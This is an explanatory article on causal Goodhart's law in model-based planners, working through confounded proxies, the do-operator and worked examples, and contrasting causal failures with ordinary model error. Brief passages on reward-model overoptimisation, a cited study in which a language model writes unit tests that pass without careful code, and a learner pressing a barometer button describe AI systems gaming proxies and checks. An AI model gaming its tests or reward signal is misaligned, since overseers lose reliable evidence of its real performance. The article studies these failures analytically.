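# Causal Goodhart and model error in model-based planners

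## What a planner, a causal model and a proxy are

A model-based planner is a system or institution that chooses its actions by using an internal model to predict their effects. Examples include a central bank that runs a forecast for every interest rate it might set and a robot that simulates a movement before making it. The method works as long as the model gets the effects of actions right. If the model treats a correlation as a cause, the planner can raise the quantity it aims at without changing what that quantity stood for. This failure is called causal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

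Suppose a farmer has recorded the level of a rain gauge in a field and the state of the crops every week for ten summers. The crops were healthy after weeks with high readings and wilted after weeks with low ones. In a dry July, the farmer gives these records to a planning program and asks for the cheapest way to get healthy crops. The program fits a model to the records, finds that high readings go with healthy crops, and searches for the cheapest way to get a high reading, which is to pour a jug of water into the gauge. The model predicts that the crops will recover once the farmer does this, but they keep wilting.

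The records correctly showed that high readings went with healthy crops, and an untouched gauge would still have been useful for forecasting the harvest. The model was wrong about the effect of acting on the gauge. Rain fills the gauge and waters the field, but no water runs from the gauge to the field. Because the model had no variable for rain, it attributed the rain's effect to the gauge. Filling the gauge with tap water also means the farmer can no longer use it to measure rainfall.

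### The planning loop

Planners differ a good deal in their machinery, but the work usually comes down to four steps.

1. The planner, or the people who run it, collect data: records of situations, of the actions someone took in them, and of what came next.
2. A learning procedure or a team of modellers turns the data into a model (other names are world model and transition model), which gives a prediction of what follows from each action in each situation.
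3. The planner searches over actions. It runs many candidate actions, or whole sequences of them, through the model, scores the predicted results and keeps the candidate with the best score.
4. The planner carries out the chosen action in the world. The result can go back into the data, and the loop starts again.

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, describes much the same sequence for model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and plans with an explicit model. The program builds its model of the world from observational data, meaning records of what happened, and then uses the model to predict and plan.

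The scoring in the third step uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that the planner optimises in place of the goal, which is what its owner really wants. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises the goal and the proxy, which it calls a metric, as functions that each assign a number to every state of the system. The person in charge knows too little about the goal to act on it directly, and so acts on the metric. On the farm, the goal is the health of the crops and the metric is the level in the gauge. A proxy can follow its goal closely through every state that has occurred so far and still be useless to a planner. According to *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, a proxy's usefulness depends on whether an improvement in it brings a matching improvement in the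 goal, and the correlation between the two is not enough to show that.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "irrigate whenever the topsoil is dry". The behaviour policy is the rule, written or not, that was followed while the data were collected. On the farm, it was to read the gauge and leave it alone, so the records contain no week in which someone filled the gauge by hand. The model therefore has to predict the effect of filling it without any examples.

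### Seeing and doing

Three variables are enough to describe the farm: a hidden cause, a proxy and a goal.

```
gauge level   ←   rain   →   crops
  (proxy)    (hidden cause)  (goal)
```

Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Rain is a confounder here because it influences both the proxy and the goal, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The diagram is a simple causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a causal model as a mathematical model of the causal relationships within a system or population. One of its uses is to predict what an intervention would do. If a modeller leaves rain out of the variables, the diagram should have a double-headed arrow between gauge and crops to mark the missing common cause. The planning program's model in effect had a single arrow from gauge to crops instead.

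Someone who walks past the field and sees a full gauge can make an observational prediction about the crops' health, written P(crops | gauge = high). It is favourable because a full gauge is evidence of rain. Someone who is about to fill the gauge needs the interventional prediction, P(crops | do(gauge = high)), which is no better than if they left the gauge empty.

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A fully specified causal model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines do(x) as an operation that deletes the equation for X, replaces it with the constant X = x, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. On the diagram, the operation removes every arrow into X, the variable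 the planner sets.

```
gauge level = high        rain   →   crops
```

The difference between the two predictions comes down to one factor in a sum over the possible amounts of rain:

```
P(crops | gauge)      =  Σ  P(crops | rain) × P(rain | gauge)
P(crops | do(gauge))  =  Σ  P(crops | rain) × P(rain)
```

The first line weights each amount of rain by its probability given the gauge reading, while the second uses its prior probability. The gauge does not appear on the right-hand side of the second line, so setting it to a different value cannot change the result.

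The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a numerical example with the same structure. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. The banana has no effect on the migraine. Overall she eats one on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on 18% of days she both has the deficiency and eats one. On days when she eats a banana, the probability of a deficiency is therefore 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, compared with 0.2 overall. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days with a banana and about 0.12 on days without. If Cheryl instead deliberately chooses whether to eat a banana, the probability of a deficiency stays at 0.2 and that of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

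These figures change what a planner would recommend. Suppose eating a banana adds one unit of pleasure and a migraine subtracts twenty. With the observational probabilities, eating scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so Cheryl should not eat the banana. With the interventional probabilities, the scores are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. These two scores differ by exactly the one unit of pleasure, which she would lose by abstaining without preventing any migraines.

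Cutting the arrows into a variable leaves the arrows out of it in place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the gas level and igniter of a gas grill determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because the effects of an intervention travel only from causes to effects. A farmer who raised soil moisture, a proxy on the path from rain to crops, would therefore have helped the crops.

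Many real actions, unlike the do-operator, shift a variable without breaking the arrows into it. Such an action is called a soft intervention. For example, regular cash payments to parolees raise their incomes, but savings, job training and help from relatives still affect those incomes. Pouring a cup of water into the rain gauge in a wet week would also be a soft intervention. The level would still rise and fall with the rain, but it would overstate the rainfall by a cupful, and the added water would do nothing for the crops.

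### Goodhart's law and its four types

Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, a paper on British monetary policy, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase that Ashton credits to a 1997 work by Strathern. The original is narrower, since it concerns regularities and control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, points out that these regularities are genuine, not flukes in the data, but depend heavily on the institutions in place at the time. The regularity linking the gauge and the crops, for example, held as long as nobody on the farm poured water into gauges. Manheim and Garrabrant list two close relatives, Campbell's law on the corruption of social indicators and the Lucas critique, the argument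 that a change in policy alters the economic relationships estimated under the old one.

Goodhart's sentence does not explain why the regularity collapses. In the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes at least four mechanisms and illustrates each with the correlation between height and basketball skill.

- Regressional Goodhart: whoever selects the highest value of a proxy also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal. Height does help at basketball, but the best player, when Garrabrant wrote, was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.
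- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme values of the proxy the world may differ from the ordinary conditions in which the correlation held. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled on a court.
- Causal Goodhart: where the correlation is not causal, raising the proxy may fail to raise the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
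- Adversarial Goodhart: once a proxy guides decisions, other people have a reason to raise it for purposes of their own. Hopefuls for the professional league might simply lie about their height.

The causal example reverses the roles used in the other examples, so height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Being tall makes people better players, so the causal arrow runs from the goal to the proxy, and no hidden third factor is necessary. Practice changes skill without changing height, just as the jug changes the gauge reading without changing the rainfall, and Garrabrant's definition covers both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined the category by whether the regulator's own action causes the collapse, which includes cases where nobody has misunderstood anything.

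### Why model-based planners are exposed

A planner needs the do-operator because each candidate in its search is something it could do, and the model has to predict what would happen if the planner did it. A weather service that estimates rainfall from gauges doesn't need the do-operator, because it only reads the gauges. The planner's model usually comes from records of what happened next under some behaviour policy, and nothing in the number it returns shows whether that number is P(Y | X) or P(Y | do(X)).

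The two kinds of prediction coincide when a planner's model has no arrows into its own actions, so the planner can use ordinary conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if Cheryl knows she is choosing her breakfast deliberately, she will believe that the arrow from the deficiency to the banana is gone. But people usually act for reasons, and when those reasons also affect the outcome and are missing from the records, a model fitted to the records includes their influence in its estimate of the action's effect.

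More records of the same kind don't necessarily help either. In Pearl's definition, the data identify an effect, given a set of assumptions, only if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same observed probabilities also give the same effect. The farm data fail this condition. A model in which the gauge waters the crops can fit the gauge and crop columns as well as one in which rain fills the gauge and waters the crops, but the two predict different results from pouring the jug into the gauge. Another ten summers of readings would not show which model is right.

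Ashton built a toy problem with the structure of the rain gauge. A dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear its coat for a walk. Air pressure, which the dog cannot observe, drives both the barometer in the house and the weather outside, and each follows the pressure nine times in ten. The barometer also has a button that sets it to "high". If high and low pressure are equally likely, an untouched high reading means sunshine with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the button was pressed, the probability is 0.5. A walk without a coat is worth 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain, so leaving the coat at home has an expected value of about 5.1 on an untouched high reading and 0 on a forced one. A learner that keeps no record of the press cannot distinguish the two readings.

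In ten training runs with the pressure hidden, DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, learned every time to press the button when the reading was low. A2C, which learns only from experience gathered under its current policy, never did. Ashton tentatively attributes the result to DQN's store mixing forced and unforced readings. Neither algorithm builds an explicit model, so the result bears on model-based planners only by analogy, through this possible cause.

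Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI and believed that such errors were easy to avoid. Manheim was less confident in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, arguing that causality is hard to infer and that a developer could therefore easily give an AI agent a world model that permits causal mistakes. The barometer example supports Manheim's view, though only on a toy problem and for one of two algorithms.

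## How to tell a causal failure from ordinary model error

Every planner's model contains errors. Most have ordinary sources, such as too few records or a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, and more data or a better curve will fix them. Neither would have helped the farmer with the rain gauge, so anyone who builds a planner or judges its plans needs to know which kind of error they have. Telling them apart requires a definition of causal Goodhart, and the two works that established the term define it differently.

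### Two definitions

In a 2017 essay, Garrabrant attributes causal Goodhart to a correlation between the proxy and the goal that isn't causal, as when someone eats caviar to become rich. He distinguishes it from the other three types by testing whether the failure goes away when one only selects cases that already have a high proxy value. For example, a grain buyer who checks the rain gauges on twenty farms and buys from those with the fullest gauges will get good crops, because rain filled the gauges. Garrabrant's own example is choosing an algorithm by its score on some test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart cannot occur.

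*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, keeps this definition and adds the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The only remedy it offers is to get the counterfactuals right, which means correctly predicting what would happen under each action the agent might take.

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the failure to the intervention instead. When the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect, a regulator (their word for whoever is in charge) who intervenes to maximise the metric can change that path, so that the metric stops tracking the goal. The metric may have tracked the goal well until the regulator acted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their paper in *New paper* (2018), describing it as a more detailed write-up of Garrabrant's taxonomy and not mentioning a new definition.

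Later writers have often confused the two definitions. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes the 2017 definition to the 2018 paper. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the proxy and the goal share a cause and optimising the proxy doesn't affect that cause. Its example is unit tests, the small programs that check whether a piece of code works. Careful development produces both correct code and tests, but a language model can write tests that pass without that care. This definition covers the rain gauge but not Garrabrant's basketball example, in which the goal causes the proxy.

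### Three forms of intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant list three general forms of causal Goodhart, which differ in the variable that the regulator sets.

```
shared cause           metric   ←   X (set)   →   goal
intermediary           goal   →   X (set)   →   metric
metric manipulation    goal   ...   X   ...   metric (set)
```

In the first form, the regulator sets a shared cause of the metric and the goal. The paper's example is a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. The teacher trains general test-taking skill, which was one reason the same pupils did well on both. Suppose, for illustration, that each score is the sum of general skill, with variance 1, and its own independent part, with variance 0.25. Their correlation is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the teacher brings every pupil up to the same high level of general skill, only the independent parts still vary, and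 the correlation falls to zero.

However, both scores have gone up, so nothing has failed by Garrabrant's definition. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the outcome may be no worse than if the regulator had done nothing. The danger is that a teacher may keep using one score to judge progress on the other after the correlation between them has disappeared.

In the second form, the regulator sets a variable on the causal chain that leads from the goal to the metric. For example, an infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers fever improves the reading without treating the infection, and the reading becomes a less reliable sign of the infection. By contrast, raising soil moisture does help the crops, because soil moisture lies on a chain that leads to the goal.

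Metric manipulation is the simplest form of causal Goodhart. The regulator sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register. The earlier relationship between the goal and the metric makes no difference. Pouring a jug of water into the rain gauge is another example, and Ashton also counts the barometer with the button as one.

### Windmills and misunderstanding

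In the paper's introductory example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, and enough of them in one area can change the wind speed there so much that the model no longer holds. The measurements behind the model were accurate, and wind does drive windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore write that the effect "does not require any uncertainty" or any incorrect understanding of the relationships.

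The same paper later attributes causal Goodhart to mistaken or missing understanding of causal effects, or to a lack of foresight. In a follow-up post on AI risk, Manheim says it is always a mistake of understanding. He also limits the term to cases where the regulator's actions change the causal structure itself. If the regulator only has the structure wrong, he classes the failure as regressional or extremal Goodhart. His example of causal Goodhart is a regulator who removes the birds that eat a crop without allowing for the other pests those birds eat.

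The wind industry has since had a real case comparable to the windmill example. On 29 October 2019 the wind-farm developer Ørsted announced lower forecasts for its offshore production. According to *Wind-Farm-Scale Blockage Effects*, a note from the technical consultancy DNV, the company had improved its method for calculating how much energy a turbine loses because of the turbines around it. Offshore Energy's *Ørsted Revises Offshore Production Forecasts Downward* explains that wind slows before it reaches the turbines, an effect engineers call blockage, and that the effect of a whole farm is larger than the sum of the effects of its turbines. Ørsted said it had "historically underestimated these blockage effects". The company knew that turbines affect the wind but misjudged the size of the effect, so this case did involve a misunderstanding.

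The conflict mostly disappears if one separates the collapse of a statistical relationship from a bad decision. A relationship can collapse without any mistake, but a plan that turns out worse than predicted on average must involve one. For example, a wind farm developer who knew exactly how much each turbine slows the wind would still find the old wind map useless once the farm was running. But the developer would have allowed for the loss when deciding how many turbines to build, and so would not regret the decision.

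Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* builds the second idea into its definition of a Goodhart failure. A failure occurs when the change in the target falls short of expectations and the agent, on learning this, sees that it should have intervened differently. An agent that knew all the relevant causal facts, and had the computing power to use them, could not fail in this sense. Mateusz adds that, strictly speaking, intervening on the variables in a causal diagram cannot change the diagram. If an action appears to break the diagram, then the diagram left out something that the action affected. In the windmill example, it left out the arrow from the windmills to the wind.

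From here on, causal Goodhart means the failure in which acting on a proxy breaks or bypasses the relation that made it track the goal. The jug bypasses the rain, as in Garrabrant's definition, and the windmills break the link between the old map and the wind. Because the term refers to a failure, it doesn't cover the teacher who raises both test scores, unless the teacher keeps trusting the old correlation. Unlike Manheim's post, this usage includes a planner that has the causal structure wrong, if it intervenes because of that error. The 2018 paper allows for this, since it classes such mistakes as regressional or extremal only when the regulator selects. The wider definition also suits someone building a planner, because records made before the planner acted don't show either kind of failure, and neither affects someone who only selects.

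### A regression with the wrong sign

On a second farm, the farmer irrigates more in hot weeks. Let X be the amount of watering, U the heat and Y the condition of the crops, each measured as a deviation from its average. Watering helps the crops and heat harms them.

```
Y = X − 3U      what watering and heat do to the crops
X = U + e       how the farmer decides how much to water
```

The term e covers reasons for watering more or less that are unrelated to the crops, such as a faulty pump or a weekend away. It is independent of the heat. Let Var(U) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.1. The records contain X and Y but no temperatures, and the planner fits a straight line to these records.

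```
Var(X)     =  1 + 0.1                   =   1.1
Cov(X, Y)  =  Var(X) − 3 Cov(U, X)      =  −1.9
slope      =  −1.9 / 1.1                ≈  −1.73
Var(Y)     =  Var(−2U + e)              =   4.1
R²         =  (−1.9)² / (1.1 × 4.1)     ≈   0.80
```

The line explains 80% of the variation in the crops, which most people would call a good fit. It predicts that each unit of water the planner withholds will improve the crops by 1.73, but each one harms them by 1. In the records, low watering was a proxy for healthy crops because it went with cool weather, but turning off the water in a heatwave doesn't cool the weather.

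More data reduce the standard error without correcting the planner's wrong answer. The standard error of the slope is about 0.09 with 100 weeks of records and about 0.009 with 10,000 weeks, but the estimate is −1.73 in both cases. A more flexible model doesn't help either. If heat and e follow normal distributions, the average of Y at each value of X lies exactly on the fitted line, so a polynomial or a neural network trained on the same two columns will learn the same line. The line is correct as an estimate of P(Y | X), and a buyer who wants fields with healthy crops, and knows only how much their owners watered, should choose the fields that got the least water.

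Suppose the farmer had instead set the watering at random, with the same spread as before. Heat would still affect the crops but would no longer be related to the watering, so the fitted slope would be +1, the true effect. R² would be 1.1/10.1, or about 0.11. A builder who picked the model that better fitted its own data would therefore pick the earlier one, whose slope has the wrong sign.

An ordinary error can be found and fixed with the existing data. On a third farm, watering is random and evenly spread between 0 and 3, and too much water drowns the plants, so Y = 4X − X². The best amount is 2, which gives 4. A straight line fitted to these records is Y = 1.5 + X, with an R² of about 0.63. It recommends the maximum of 3 and predicts 4.5, but the actual result is 3. The error is visible in the records, because the line is too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle. If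 the modeller adds a squared term and refits to the same data, the model recovers the true curve and recommends 2. On the second farm, no term built from X alone could have corrected the model.

### Five errors and three tests

The examples suggest three questions to ask about any suspected error. Does the error show up in held-out data from the old policy? Would more data from that policy fix it? Would it still matter to someone who was selecting among existing cases instead of intervening?

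| Error | Do held-out data from the old policy reveal it? | Does more such data cure it? | Does it survive selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes, the model does worse on them than on its training data | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong functional form | Yes, the misses form a pattern | Only with a better curve | Yes |
| Extrapolation | No | Only if the old policy sometimes enters the new region | Yes, if the selected cases lie there |
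| Confounding | No | No | No |
| Response to the policy itself | No | No | No, unless selecting also provokes a response |

The first two rows show ordinary misspecification. A slope estimated wrongly from a small sample, or a straight line fitted where a curve was needed, misleads a buyer as much as a planner. On the third farm, a buyer who trusted the straight line would pay most for the fields with the most water and get worse crops than fields with a water level of 2 produce.

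Extrapolation is the easiest of the five to confuse with a causal failure, because held-out data don't reveal it either. Suppose the third farmer had never watered more than 1 unit. A straight line fits the curve over that range with an R² above 0.99. At 4 units the line predicts a crop of about 12, but the true figure is 0. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a form of extremal Goodhart, in which a modeller drops the higher-order terms because they are small in the region observed. The third test distinguishes it from confounding. A buyer who trusted the line and came across a neighbour's field that had received 4 units would expect a crop of about 12 and find none.

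In the confounding row, the old data correctly show which outcomes accompanied each action, but planning requires predicting what would happen if the planner set the action itself. A model without a column for heat is a partial model because it omits something the behaviour policy reacted to.

The last row covers changes that the plan itself causes, whether physical, as with the wind farm, or from people adjusting to a new rule, as in the Lucas critique. Held-out records contain no evidence of such a response because they predate it. The exception for selection matters in practice because if a grain buyer relies on rain gauges every year, farmers will eventually fill them with a hose.

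A fall in the goal is not on the list of tests for causal failure, because selection alone can cause it without any intervention. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model optimisation purely as selection, keeping only cases whose metric exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and its discrepancy from the metric are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the threshold even though its correlation with the metric goes to zero. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is low, the expected goal falls towards its minimum.

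### The case against a separate name

Some researchers would call all of this distribution shift, meaning that the conditions a model meets in use differ from those it learned under. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about programs that learn to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. A self-driving car trained on a human driver's records can learn that the best predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago. If it then brakes once by mistake on the road, that action influences its next decision, and it keeps braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) had diagnosed such failures as "causal misidentification", a mistake about what causes the expert's actions.

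Spencer and colleagues reject the diagnosis of confounding. A confounder makes P(action | situation) differ from P(action | do(situation)). In the experiments at issue, the supposed confounder was the previous situation and action, which were both in the records. If every variable is observed and the data are unlimited and cover every kind of situation, plain copying converges on the expert's behaviour. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failure came from finite data or a misspecified model, made worse by feedback. They call it "simply another manifestation of covariate shift", a change in the distribution of the model's inputs.

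They also concede that if the confounder is unobserved, the copying program will do badly even with infinite data. Their argument therefore shows that people can mistake an ordinary error for a causal one, and they separate the two with the question that appears as the second test in the table. They would still classify the unobserved case as a shift, and in a sense it is one, since the planner's new policy changes how watering and heat occur together.

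Some experimental evidence supports treating the distinction as one of degree. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) compares a regression model that uses only the direct causes of the outcome with one that uses any variable that helps. Both are tested on data altered by random soft interventions of increasing strength. The non-causal model benefits from its extra information under weak interventions, but its worst-case performance deteriorates rapidly as the interventions get stronger, while the causal model's stays stable. The paper concludes that non-causal methods can be close to optimal where only mild shifts are likely.

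The second farm shows the same pattern, but also a limit to that conclusion. Suppose the planner adds a random amount d, averaging zero, to the farmer's usual watering. The mean squared error of the fitted line is then about 0.82 + 7.44 Var(d). The true causal rule, which predicts Y = X because it has no temperature data, has an error of 9 however large d is. The fitted line forecasts better until the variance of d reaches 1.1, the variance that watering had originally. But however small d is, the line gets the direction of the planner's own effect wrong, so a planner that uses it to compare a little more water with a little less will choose the wrong one.

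The second farm is a textbook case of omitted-variable bias. The fitted slope equals the true effect of watering plus the effect of heat multiplied by the slope of heat on watering, or 1 − 3 × (1/1.1). Adding heat to the regression changes the coefficient on X to 1, which is a good reason to look for a missing variable before inventing new theory. But omitting a variable does not bias the estimated effect when the variable is unrelated to the action, as when the farmer drew lots. It only makes the model's predictions less precise. Whether an omission biases the estimate depends on how the behaviour policy chose its actions, which cannot be determined from the model's fit or the size of the data set.

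Mateusz instead treats every Goodhart problem as a misunderstanding of causal relationships. The agent can be wrong about the structure of the causal diagram, the functions that connect its variables, or the distribution of the random parts. Garrabrant's causal type becomes an error about the structure, and his extremal type becomes a special case of an error about the functions. The scheme is tidy, but it counts both a small sample and a hidden confounder as causal misunderstandings, and a builder needs to treat them differently.

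### Causal Goodhart in reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) merged the categories in yet another way. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones, so that developers can train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its outputs. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the gold model's score first rose and later fell.

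Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Their example is answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. They treat random noise as a special case, because it contributes to the proxy score, and so correlates with it, but has no causal link to quality. They expected causal and regressional Goodhart to look alike in their experiments, and they attributed the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart.

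The example fits poorly with Garrabrant's test. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy only selects one. If informativeness makes ordinary answers longer, the longest answer should also tend to be more informative, so picking it should improve quality. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself and can teach it to pad its answers. A causal failure should therefore be stronger under reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores under both methods. This is weak evidence that causal failures played little part, since the experiment was not designed to isolate them. The proxy models also read the same answers as the gold model, so the gold score did not depend on anything hidden from them, and training them on more comparisons did reduce the problem.

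*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model with a hidden variable, user engagement, that raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. People's preferences depend only on content, but the reward model has just a noisy measurement of it. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measurement misses. Padding an answer then raises its score. Adjusting for the causal structure reduces the weight to about 0. The spurious effect is built into the simulation, so the result cannot show how common such effects are in real reward models. It does show one way causal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart. The weight of 0.53 is correct for prediction, and more records of the same kind would confirm it.

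### Where the boundary blurs

Giving causal failure a separate name is useful mainly because it changes what a builder does next. A builder who suspects sampling noise collects more records, and one who suspects the wrong curve tries another. A builder who suspects confounding needs a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement of the missing variable or some weeks of random watering, and should give no weight to a high score on held-out data. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, divides the category further. It separates the classic confounder from two other causal structures, which it calls mirror confounding and cascading, and reports that a model trained without regard to the structure can end up misaligned with the true goal.

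A confounded proxy does not always lead to a bad plan. The relevant question in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected value, when both expectations are about the consequences of following it. For example, if each unit of heat on the second farm did only half a unit of harm, the fitted slope would be about +0.55 instead of the true +1. The planner would underestimate the benefit of watering but would still water.

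Several cases fall between the rows of the table. Leaving a confounder out of the model is an ordinary omission if the data include it and a causal problem if they don't, so adding a thermometer would move the second farm from one row to another. An intervention can also take the planner beyond its data. The first farm's records include no week in which the gauge was filled with tap water, and one could describe the jug as extrapolation if the data had a column for the water's source. Wind farms are harder to place. One turbine barely affects the wind reaching the others, but a hundred affect it a good deal. An engineer could treat the resulting loss as a response to the policy or as extrapolation to more turbines than anyone had observed, and would need measurements from a large working farm in either case.

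## How a planner's data give it a wrong causal model

Causal errors can enter a planner's model at the first step of the planning loop, before anyone fits a line to the data. On the second farm, the sign was wrong because the farmer watered more in hot weeks and recorded only the watering. Records may also fail to show that the planner itself moved an indicator, and they often don't show which of two variables caused the other. Only some of these faults leave traces in the data that a builder can look for.

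### What the behaviour policy knew

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) uses a small game called FuzzyBear to explain the problem. An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met and then hugs it or runs away. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home.

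```
visit forest  →  teddy   (0.5)  →  hug:  1       run:  0
              →  grizzly (0.5)  →  hug: −0.5     run:  0
stay home     →  0.6
```

The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Staying at home earns 0.6, so the agent should stay at home.

Suppose a planner learns from the agent's past games, using a model that predicts the reward from the two actions alone. This is a partial model, because it has no variable for the bear. Partial models are useful because predicting everything an agent will see, such as every camera frame, takes a lot of computation, and most of the detail doesn't affect the decision. MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, also predicts rewards without predicting what it will see.

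If the agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, the records show a reward close to 1 after "visit, hug" and close to 0 after "visit, run". The model learns the observational prediction:

```
P(r | visit, hug)  =  Σ  P(bear | visit, hug) × P(r | bear, hug)

                            P(bear | visit) × π(hug | bear)
P(bear | visit, hug)  =  -------------------------------------
                          Σ  P(bear′ | visit) × π(hug | bear′)
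```

The sums run over the two kinds of bear, and π is the behaviour policy. It enters through π(hug | bear), the probability that the agent hugged a bear of that kind. The planner needs the interventional prediction, which doesn't contain π at all:

```
P(r | do(visit), do(hug))  =  Σ  P(bear | visit) × P(r | bear, hug)
```

Suppose the agent chose correctly for 90% of bears, hugging nine in ten teddies and one in ten grizzlies. Then 90% of the bears it hugged were teddies, so the first formula gives an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, while the second gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The planner compares 0.85 with the 0.6 it would get at home and goes to the forest. If it carries out its plan and hugs whatever it meets, it earns 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear first and decides not to hug grizzlies, it earns 0.5 on average, which is still less than at home.

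The model in effect treats the decision to hug as evidence that the bear is a teddy. Someone watching the agent from a distance could sensibly infer this, but a planner at home hasn't seen a bear yet and learns nothing about one by deciding to hug it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on models that predict sequences and then act on their own predictions, calls such mistaken inferences delusions. When a model conditions on its own action as if it had observed someone else take it, it infers things about the action's causes as well as its effects, but only the inferences about the effects are valid.

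The size of the error depends on how well the agent used to play. If it handled a fraction q of each kind of bear correctly, the model's estimate for hugging is 1.5q − 0.5.

| Bears handled correctly | Model's estimate for hugging | True average for hugging | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.35 | 0.25 | Home |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Home |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.25 | Forest |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.25 | Forest |
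| 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | Forest |

The planner goes wrong if the agent was right at least about 73% of the time while the data were being collected, and the estimate gets worse as the agent gets better. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the models that 500 randomly generated policies would produce. The partial model was too optimistic after good policies and too pessimistic after bad ones. If the agent was right 50% of the time, the estimate is correct, because the agent was hugging at random and its choice was unrelated to the bear. Collecting all the data at random would therefore remove the bias, but in a complicated environment a random policy needs enormous amounts of data to reach the situations that matter.

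As with any confounded model, held-out games from the same agent would not reveal the fault. When the agent acts correctly 90% of the time, it hugs half of the bears it meets, so the model predicts an average of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 per visit, which is what the agent earned. The error shows up when the planner acts on the model. In one experiment, Rezende and colleagues used records in which the agent visited the forest half of the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the partial model. The model predicted that this policy would earn more than 0.6, but it earned less. A shortfall like this is a warning but doesn't prove confounding, because other model errors can also make a plan look better than it is.

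A builder can sometimes find evidence that the causal model is wrong before the planner acts, if the records come from several people or policies of different skill. Records from a novice who is right about 60% of bears would give an estimate of 0.40 for hugging, and records from an expert who is right about 90% would give 0.85. The effect of setting the action doesn't depend on who chose it in the past, so the two estimates can't both be right. This check works only if the novice and the expert faced the same mixture of bears.

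MuZero did surprisingly well in these games because it gives some weight to its estimate for the first action alone, "visit the forest". That estimate is correct because the model has all the information the agent had when it made that choice. With the 90% agent, the estimate is 0.425, which is less than 0.6. Only the second action depends on information the model lacks, and a simpler search was misled once it looked far enough ahead to include that action.

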